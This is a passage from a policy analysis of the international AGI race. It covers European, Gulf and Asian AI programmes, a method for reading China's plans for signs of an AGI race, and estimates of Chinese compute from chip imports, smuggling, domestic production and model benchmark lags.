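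Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. They will pool public compute and private investment in a research laboratory for "sovereign AI", according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and should start in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

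EFAI's compute is modest. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. It is a weak source because it is Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of a French press report. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, EFAI would have about 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The laboratory is also meant to study new designs such as world models, which makes sense for a group that cannot compete on scale.

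A third European scheme is mainly industrial policy. Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry, Krempl (2026) reported in September in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*. In December, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, closed a Paris conference at which eight large European companies had promised to cooperate on AI projects. His remark there that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*) is not evidence of a European crash programme.

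### What RAND Europe concluded

The fullest public assessment of Europe's position is a study by Negele and colleagues, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published in late 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and consider it plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared in any of the three areas they examined: European governments' ability to see what is happening in AI, Europe's resources and bargaining power to respond, and the coherence of its plans.

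On awareness, the study compares the EU's AI Office, which started with €46 million, with Britain's institute, which started with £100 million, although the EU office has far more people to protect and stronger legal powers. Germany had no equivalent body at all. On resources, it gives these figures:

- European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones.
- The EU had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China.
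- EU start-ups attracted about 6 percent of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.
- Electricity for industry cost 158 percent more than in the United States in 2023.

The compute figure is the least certain, because it comes from a dataset that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represented government machines. Much of Europe's large-scale computing is public, so its true share might be lower still. The gap in models looks small but had large commercial effects. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $10 billion in June 2025, while Mistral, Europe's leading developer, expected $60 million for the year. Negele and colleagues also expect the gap to widen as leading models do more of the work of AI development.

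Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American companies want access to a market of some 440 million consumers. But ASML relies on American technology, and Europe depends on the United States for defence and cloud computing, so withholding the machines from America's chip suppliers would be dangerous. Europe can probably use these assets to negotiate access to AI more easily than to overtake other countries in developing it.

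Above all, the study recommends that the Commission's president order an AGI Preparedness Report. A politically senior and technically credible person would lead the report, finish it within about six months and present it to the heads of EU governments. It would cover how Europe can gain economically while remaining sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

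Another report might go largely unimplemented. A year after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, the model for this one, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of that report's 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues reply that a study is still worthwhile because mistakes on this scale would be very expensive. Data centres costing hundreds of billions of euros could be wasted if the technology changed, and choices about defence, jobs and energy affect one another. This is a good reason to do a quick study before the largest commitments, but not to delay cheaper steps such as hiring more technical staff, which their paper treats as mostly a question of political will.

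### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has money, cheap energy and leaders who take AGI seriously. Its 2017 national strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031 and predates most official talk of AGI. Negele and colleagues cite reports that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in AGI, including Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser (misidentified in the study as the president). The state-backed investor MGX is a major funder of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI.

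Under a 2025 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for a huge campus in Abu Dhabi. That would be enough for a serious AGI effort if one Emirati team could use them all, but the reported terms reserved only about a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and left the rest to American companies. The Emirates also agreed to match American security standards and to invest in American data centres on a similar scale. For now the country mainly hosts and finances AGI programmes that belong to others.

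Saudi Arabia is taking a similar approach. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company launched in May 2025 to supply everything from data centres to Arabic language models. It too needs American permission to buy the best chips.

### Japan, South Korea, India and Russia

Japan announced a plan in November 2024 for more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in public support for AI and chip factories by 2030. The total includes the factories, so it is not directly comparable to an AI laboratory's budget.

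In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national foundation models. Their target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, a goal that reflects a desire for independence rather than first place. South Korea's science ministry has also sought money for research specifically on AGI.

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The money pays for shared chips, datasets, training and Indian models, with wide access as the main goal.

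Russia's 2019 national AI strategy lists universal or "strong" AI, an older term close to AGI, among the goals of basic research. Few governments have stated this aim as explicitly, but Russia cannot legally buy advanced American chips and lacks the computing power to turn the aim into a programme.

All of these figures date from 2025 or earlier. They are a starting point for checking the four countries, but they may not cover newer or less public efforts.

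### Which programmes come closest

| | Aim | Resources | Who directs the work | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Successful British AI companies | £500 million, plus £60 million announced in October 2026 | Fund managers choose investments; founders run the research | Aims and investments public |
| EU gigafactories | Computing capacity in Europe | €10 billion offered; at least 700,000 chips planned | Winning bidders | Call for bids public |
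| EFAI | Frontier research and European independence | Over €1 billion; perhaps 100 million GPU-hours a year | Seven governments, the Commission and private partners | Described as an open laboratory |
| UAE campus | Income from compute and a leading role in AI | Up to 500,000 imported chips a year | Emirati and American companies | Main terms known, contracts private |

On present evidence, none of these is an AGI programme. EFAI is the closest, because it will do its own research on frontier models, but it has not started and AGI is not its stated aim. The Emirates may be able to set up a large programme most quickly, since a few people there could redirect a great deal of money without a long public debate.

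### Whether pooling could produce a new contender

Even if European governments gave one team the whole capacity of all seven gigafactories, the team would have less than a third of OpenAI's compute in mid-2028, assuming that OpenAI's compute doubles every year, which is far slower than its recent growth. If all the gigafactories were open by then and each of their 700,000 chips did the work of four H100s, the team would have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but OpenAI would have about 9.6 million by mid-2028. The European team would also still have to learn how to train models at that scale.

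Getting governments and companies to agree on a joint project would be harder than finding the resources for it. Each gigafactory will have its own owners and customers, and EU decisions on budgets and taxes often need unanimity. Hungary alone once delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. A project built on American chips would also need the US government's continued consent, which a declared rival to American laboratories might lose. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states would bring researchers, memory chips and money, but also more governments that could block a decision.

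A new method could matter more than pooled hardware. If world models or some other approach needed far less compute, a laboratory like EFAI might find it first. The larger companies could then copy it and run it on many times more chips, unless the laboratory kept it secret, which would conflict with its founding commitment to open research. A market crash that made investors stop funding the American companies would help middle powers more than a new method would. Bego thinks a crash could shift competition towards cheaper, open models, but those would still do more to help a country use AI than to help it reach AGI first.

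For the next two or three years, middle powers are more likely to affect the race as suppliers, hosts and customers than as contenders. EFAI would count as a contender if its members gave one research director tens of billions of euros and exclusive use of several gigafactories.

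## Judging a government's intentions from its plans and speeches

Outside the United States, only China has the companies, researchers and money for a serious attempt at AGI in the next few years, so its government's intentions matter more than most. Beijing publishes many plans, and experts who read the same ones disagree about whether they describe a race to AGI. The claim "China is racing to AGI" is therefore a good example for showing a procedure that works for any government. An analyst splits the claim into parts, goes back to the original wording of the documents, ranks them by authority, and compares their wording with budgets and deadlines. The procedure covers only what a government has made public, so it cannot rule out a hidden programme.

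### Step 1: split the claim

"China" can mean the leaders of the Communist Party, a ministry, a city or a company. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* favours the sceptic on government policy, but objects that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists".

"Racing" is just as vague. A government can let researchers explore AGI, pay them to do so, or try to get there before a rival at the expense of its other goals. It can also expect AGI in three years or in thirty. The original claim therefore contains at least four:

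- Some Chinese companies want to build AGI.
- Chinese ministries and cities fund research on general AI.
- China's national leaders want researchers to explore AGI.
- China's national leaders are trying to reach AGI before the United States, within a few years, and are moving money and chips to do it.

Only the last of these describes a race, and only that one would justify an emergency response. DeepSeek's founder certainly wants AGI, but that is poor evidence of what the Party's leaders want.

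### Step 2: go to the original wording

The dispute is over the meaning of the Chinese term 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose". The whole term can mean either AGI or AI that does many tasks instead of one, such as an ordinary chatbot.

Translators render the same six-character Chinese term as either "general purpose artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). CSET uses the first even in an interview with Zhu Songchun, whose Beijing institute exists to build AGI and has the term in its name. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes Alibaba's chief executive using the term for a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities". Neither translation is always right, so the choice depends on context.

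One way to tell what is meant by AGI in an announcement is to look at what people are expected to do with it. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes two competitions in December 2023 for applications of 通用人工智能 (AGI). One in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui more than 300 teams. Nobody can apply AGI before it exists, so the organisers evidently meant large models and similar tools.

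It also helps to ask what a writer contrasts the term with, though the answer can be less clear than it looks. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. A follow-up article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, contrasted this with "specialised" AI that can do only one kind of task. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both conclude that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. But the passage that Chan quotes also calls the technology "strong AI" and describes a machine that generalises as people do, and that is a fair popular description of AGI. The article is better evidence that the leaders were in no hurry, because it described the technology as being at an early stage, according to ChinaTalk.

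Three national documents matter most. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for the whole field, available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). It mentions general AI once, in a line about mathematical models and theories. The second is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ opinions. It is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. It supports "multi-path technology exploration" in model research but, as Chan notes, does not refer directly to AGI.

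The third is the *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which the National People's Congress adopted in March for 2026 to 2030. After encouraging work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, it adds the twelve characters 探索通用人工智能发展路径. English versions usually say "explore pathways towards AGI". The Chinese has no word for "towards", and adding it makes AGI sound like a goal that the leaders have already chosen. A closer translation is "explore paths for developing general AI".

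| | 2017 plan | AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | State Council | State Council | National People's Congress |
| Wording on general AI | Research on "data-driven" models and theories | No direct reference | Explore paths for developing it |
| Date or budget for general AI | None | None | None |
| Main dated targets for AI | World leadership in some fields by 2025; main centre of innovation by 2030 | Use of agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | Continues the AI+ programme |

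The plan's next sentence deals separately with 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models. Qian argues from this that readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer can. This is the best textual argument for translating the term as AGI, because the drafters already had another name for models like today's. It would also explain why Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national document to mention AGI, although the same six characters were in the 2017 plan. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), still prefers "general-purpose AI". The drafters probably meant something beyond today's models, but without an official definition nobody can tell how far beyond.

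### Step 3: rank the documents

A city's competition and a Politburo decision should not count equally. A rough order for China, from most to least authoritative, is:

1. decisions of the Party's Central Committee and official accounts of Politburo meetings;
2. the Five-Year Plan;
3. State Council plans and the premier's annual work report;
4. ministries' instructions for carrying these out;
5. provincial and city plans;
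6. newspaper articles, think-tank reports and scientists' speeches.

Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan's line on AGI therefore carries more weight than anything in a city's plan. But the legislature draws up the national plan from a Party proposal, which CSET describes as "highly authoritative". According to AI Safety in China, the plan is the first major national document since 2023 to use the term AGI. If so, the Party's October 2025 proposal didn't use it, and someone added it at a later, slightly less authoritative stage.

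Where a phrase appears in a document also matters. Qian points out that AGI is absent from the Five-Year Plan's executive summary. It is also absent from the premier's work report of the same month, which sets priorities for one year, and Costigan sensibly infers that Beijing regards AGI as a longer-term goal. The plan's declaration on AGI takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, as a participant observed in a LessWrong forum thread whose title, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, gives a very different impression.

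Counting how often a plan mentions AI is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, counted 52 mentions in the new plan against six in its predecessor, whereas AI Safety in China counted 30. Both counts show that AI as a whole has become more important to planners, but not whether AGI has. Tone is no more reliable. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan "remarkably subdued" about AI, while Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thought China's industrial policy was now organised around it.

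Low-ranking documents can still be early signs of national policy. In 2023 Beijing's city government wrote of "exploring new paths" to general AI, in words very close to those of the national plan three years later. By then the idea had moved up from a city government to the national legislature, but it had not become more definite.

An analyst also has to consider a speech's audience. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. He may be right, so a reassuring speech like this should count for less than an instruction to Chinese officials, who are supposed to act on it.

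### Step 4: compare the words with budgets and deadlines

Numbers in a national plan matter partly because lower-level officials copy them. On 31 July 2026 Chongqing's city government published its own AI plan, which repeats the national target of over 90 percent adoption by 2030 and adds one for AI industries worth 250 billion yuan. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a set of instructions translated by CSET, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Ambitious officials can work towards targets like these, but the AGI line in the Five-Year Plan has no date, budget or responsible agency, so nobody can be judged to have missed it.

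Chinese governments have announced large sums for AI, but little of the money has been specifically for AGI. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. Even if each chip was as powerful as an H100, OpenAI had more than a thousand times as much compute at the end of that year. The Bank of China's AI programme is much larger, at 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

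The Five-Year Plan is also cautious about large computing projects. It tells officials to study whether to build ultra-large AI clusters, but does not order them to build any. Seven months earlier, the State Council had asked for breakthroughs in the technology for such clusters, so a decision to build one would be a natural next step. Whether that cluster was evidence that the government was pursuing AGI would depend on who was allowed to use it.

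China's chip industry shows how the state acts when it considers a technology urgent. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The third round of its national chip fund was worth $47 billion, Huawei coordinates the factories and equipment makers, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". China has no comparable date, fund or coordinator for AGI. A government that only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers would make the same effort on chips, though the chips could later serve an AGI programme.

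Even the plan's diplomatic promises are more concrete than its line on AGI. It committed China to helping found a World AI Cooperation Organization. By the 2026 World AI Conference, the organisation had 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

### Four readings of the same evidence

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, makes the fullest case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. He calls it a "top-priority project" and traces this priority from the 2017 plan through a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping and city schemes to the AI+ opinions. The Five-Year Plan, which appeared five months after Johnson's paper, fits the trend he described. He is also right that a government can spread AI through the economy and pursue AGI at the same time, so adoption targets don't show that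 it is indifferent to AGI.

But much of his case depends on treating other words as if they meant AGI. In a 2018 speech, Xi urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones", but Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI. He concludes from a ministry meeting about "general large models" that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, yet the Five-Year Plan lists those models separately from general AI. He also says the AI+ opinions made AGI-linked targets official, but their numerical targets are for adoption. If AGI is a top priority, Johnson needs to explain why the leaders have given it no target of its own. He expected more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability, but the plan set neither for AGI.

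Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve industry and services, and that AGI is not their goal. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes competition over efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots. He gives several reasons for the policymakers' attitude: Chinese leaders are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, they see AI as more like electricity than a break in history, and many in China think they could catch up quickly if the Americans got there first. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has argued that Chinese teams rapidly copy a technical approach once someone has proved it works.

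Chan's best evidence is that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls on them. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would probably have bought every H200 it could get. The limits are therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but much weaker evidence against a long-term aim, because a government that expected AGI around 2040 might also protect its own chip industry.

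Chan's spending comparison is less persuasive as evidence of intent. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. Chan's reading also does not explain why the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI at all, or why the state supports institutes whose stated purpose is to build it.

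The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay of September 2025, likewise holds that Beijing puts long-term development first and calls the story of a US-China race misleading. Its headline compares China with American companies, which is not quite fair, because the American government has no known AGI programme either and several Chinese founders talk about AGI much as their American rivals do. The two countries do differ, but by less when one compares their governments and their companies separately.

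Some analysts take a position between Johnson's and Chan's. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, which is hard to reconcile with Chan's comparison to electricity. But a government can consider AI exceptionally important without believing that the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

Qian thinks Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will change everything). She bases this on the wording of the Five-Year Plan and on signs that scientists are influencing the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. The plan's reference to swarm intelligence resembles a 2025 speech on AGI by another scientist, Zhang Ya-qin.

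This evidence of influence is suggestive but weak. Researchers everywhere talk about agents and multimodal models, so the drafters could have picked up such terms from many places. According to Chan, Xi did not mention AGI at the meeting that Zheng briefed, but Johnson interprets Xi's call there to "win the advantage" in AI as tacit support for AGI. Xi would probably call for China to lead in AI whether or not he had AGI in mind, so the speech gives little reason to favour either reading.

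Qian also warns against looking for American terms such as recursive self-improvement, which Chinese laboratories rarely use for their work on automating AI research. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for instance, presented its self-improving system as a contribution to the AI+ adoption targets. Such wording is a problem for any method based on official language, including the one described here. The problem is worse when judging laboratories than when judging national leaders, who have to tell thousands of officials what they want.

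Qian's description of Beijing fits the published evidence best. Some Chinese companies want AGI, ministries and cities fund work under that name, and the national leaders probably want researchers to explore it. There is no good public evidence that the leaders are racing to get it first. The biggest gap in this assessment is the armed forces. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* presents an article from the army's newspaper, which shows that military writers are thinking about AGI but not that anyone is building it for them. The same source reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see what was happening in the defence sector.

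### What would change the verdict

Chan suggests watching chip imports, control of compute and the openness of models. The table adds official commitments to his list and gives an innocent explanation for each observation.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a race | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The work report or a State Council plan gives AGI a budget, a date or a lead agency | Officials would have to deliver it | The drafters mean general-purpose AI |
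| The state builds an ultra-large cluster and reserves it for one team | A race needs concentrated chips | The team works on weather, weapons or another large problem |
| The state takes over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent | Leaders would be sacrificing profitable services | Planners want to use scarce chips more efficiently |
| Beijing drops its limits on Nvidia chips | Speed would matter more than self-reliance | Chinese factories cannot meet ordinary demand |
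| Beijing orders laboratories to stop releasing their best models | Secrecy protects a lead | Leaders fear misuse or want more revenue |

The openness of Chinese models may already be changing. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi again praised open source and described AI as a public good, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models. But Asia Society noted press reports at the time that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Restrictions alone would be weak evidence of a race, because a government might also impose them out of concern about hacking.

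A dedicated budget would be much stronger evidence of the government's intentions if an official definition showed that 通用人工智能 meant AGI. The next regular occasion for such an announcement is the legislature's annual session in March 2027, when the premier presents the work report.

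## Estimating what a rival could build from chips, electricity and released models

China's leaders have not publicly committed themselves to a race for AGI, but they could change their minds much faster than they could build data centres. An analyst can estimate China's capacity to build AGI by working forward from its chips and electricity to the largest model it could train, or backward from the models that Chinese companies have released.

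### From chips to a training run

The basic calculation is one line of multiplication:

**training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they deliver only a share of that peak, called utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or FLOP. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 140 megawatts.

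Outsiders rarely know these inputs well. The table changes one at a time, then all three together.

| Input changed | Low value | Result (10²⁶ FLOP) | High value | Result (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 1.7 | 200,000 | 6.9 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 2.2 | 50% | 4.3 |
| Length of run | 60 days | 2.1 | 180 days | 6.2 |
| All three | | 0.65 | | 15.6 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ 24-fold, though the errors would rarely all be in the same direction. The number of chips deserves the most effort, because sales figures, customs records and satellite images all provide evidence of it, while usually only the developer knows how long a training run lasted. Analysts can also confuse number formats. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so mixing the two makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

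Estimates based on electricity are rougher than the 1.4-kilowatt figure implies. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for its computers and an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts each even before cooling, which is higher than OpenAI's figure because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. A 140-megawatt site could therefore hold about 125,000 H100 equivalents if it resembled OpenAI's sites, but fewer than 67,000 if it resembled Huawei's.

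Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The 100,000-chip example would have been close to the frontier in mid-2025. Companies do not publish figures for their newest models, but a quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times as much as the example. On paper, Horinger could do about 2.8 × 10²⁶ in the same time.

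### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. It put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The next month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators took the figure as the full cost of matching the best American AI. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, as investors questioned whether AI would still need so many chips.

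The formula suggests that the figure was reported honestly. The chip-hours equal 2,048 chips running for 57 days, which at 40 percent utilisation gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a similar total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1 percent of the 100,000-chip example.

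But the $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the price of buying chips instead of renting them. The figure therefore doesn't show that export controls had failed or that DeepSeek was lying, as many readers concluded after comparing it with what American companies spend on entire data centres. DeepSeek has since raised about $23 billion, which suggests that competing at the frontier costs far more than $6 million.

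### How many chips each side has

Neither government publishes a reliable count of AI chips, so analysts add up the chips a country gets through each channel. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this for China, measuring the total in H100 equivalents and using data mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
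| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases and press reports, fed into a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known foreign sites, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, reached almost the same total. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that gave the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million inside China implied by ChinaTalk's figures.

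The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's own chips. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so those shares imply roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from public allegations covering about 282,000 H100 equivalents, discounts them for false or failed cases, and scales up for undetected smuggling, on the assumption that about a quarter is detected, which is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. The other multiplies the number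 of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells.

Nearly 90 percent of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If those chips never went to China, the alleged total falls by almost 40 percent. The published estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI reused part of that estimate's method.

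Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, or about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. It also notes that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The ratio could overstate smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers.

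Domestic production is easier to estimate from the scarcest component, which for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei's stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese-made memory could support in 2026, added a chip model that uses slower memory, and got about 1.5 million chips. By specification, these equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, but they deliver less in use because Huawei's software is less mature. Nvidia was on course to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, so a year-old estimate of national chip stocks is badly out of date.

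**Rented chips** are China's largest channel and the easiest for Washington to close. Chinese companies could generally rent restricted American chips in third countries if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was Chinese. In November 2026 the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued a rule to end this (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States would have 12 times China's compute in 2027, instead of 6 times, if it strictly enforced controls on renting and smuggling and stopped licensing Nvidia's H200 chips. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China's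 own chip production grows.

If the Chinese government had seized every AI chip in China at the end of 2025, it would have had slightly more compute on paper than OpenAI, but it could not have used all of those chips for one training run. About 1.5 million were Nvidia H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. Others were Chinese chips of several incompatible designs, or smuggled chips that Nvidia would not repair.

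### How many months behind

Released models are evidence of what a rival has done, unlike chip counts, which describe what it could do. The usual method measures how long a rival lags behind the leader. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, scores 337 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

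Since the best open-weight models are usually Chinese, analysts often use this lag to measure the gap between the two countries. The measure is only rough. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, but that does not mean the United States trails China.

Other measures give longer lags. The comparison below draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks.

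| What the test measures | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
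| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most revealing, because developers can train on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. The choice of unit also matters, because two models a few points apart on a leaderboard can be several months apart in time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Some Chinese developers are less confident. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap "may be widening", according to Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

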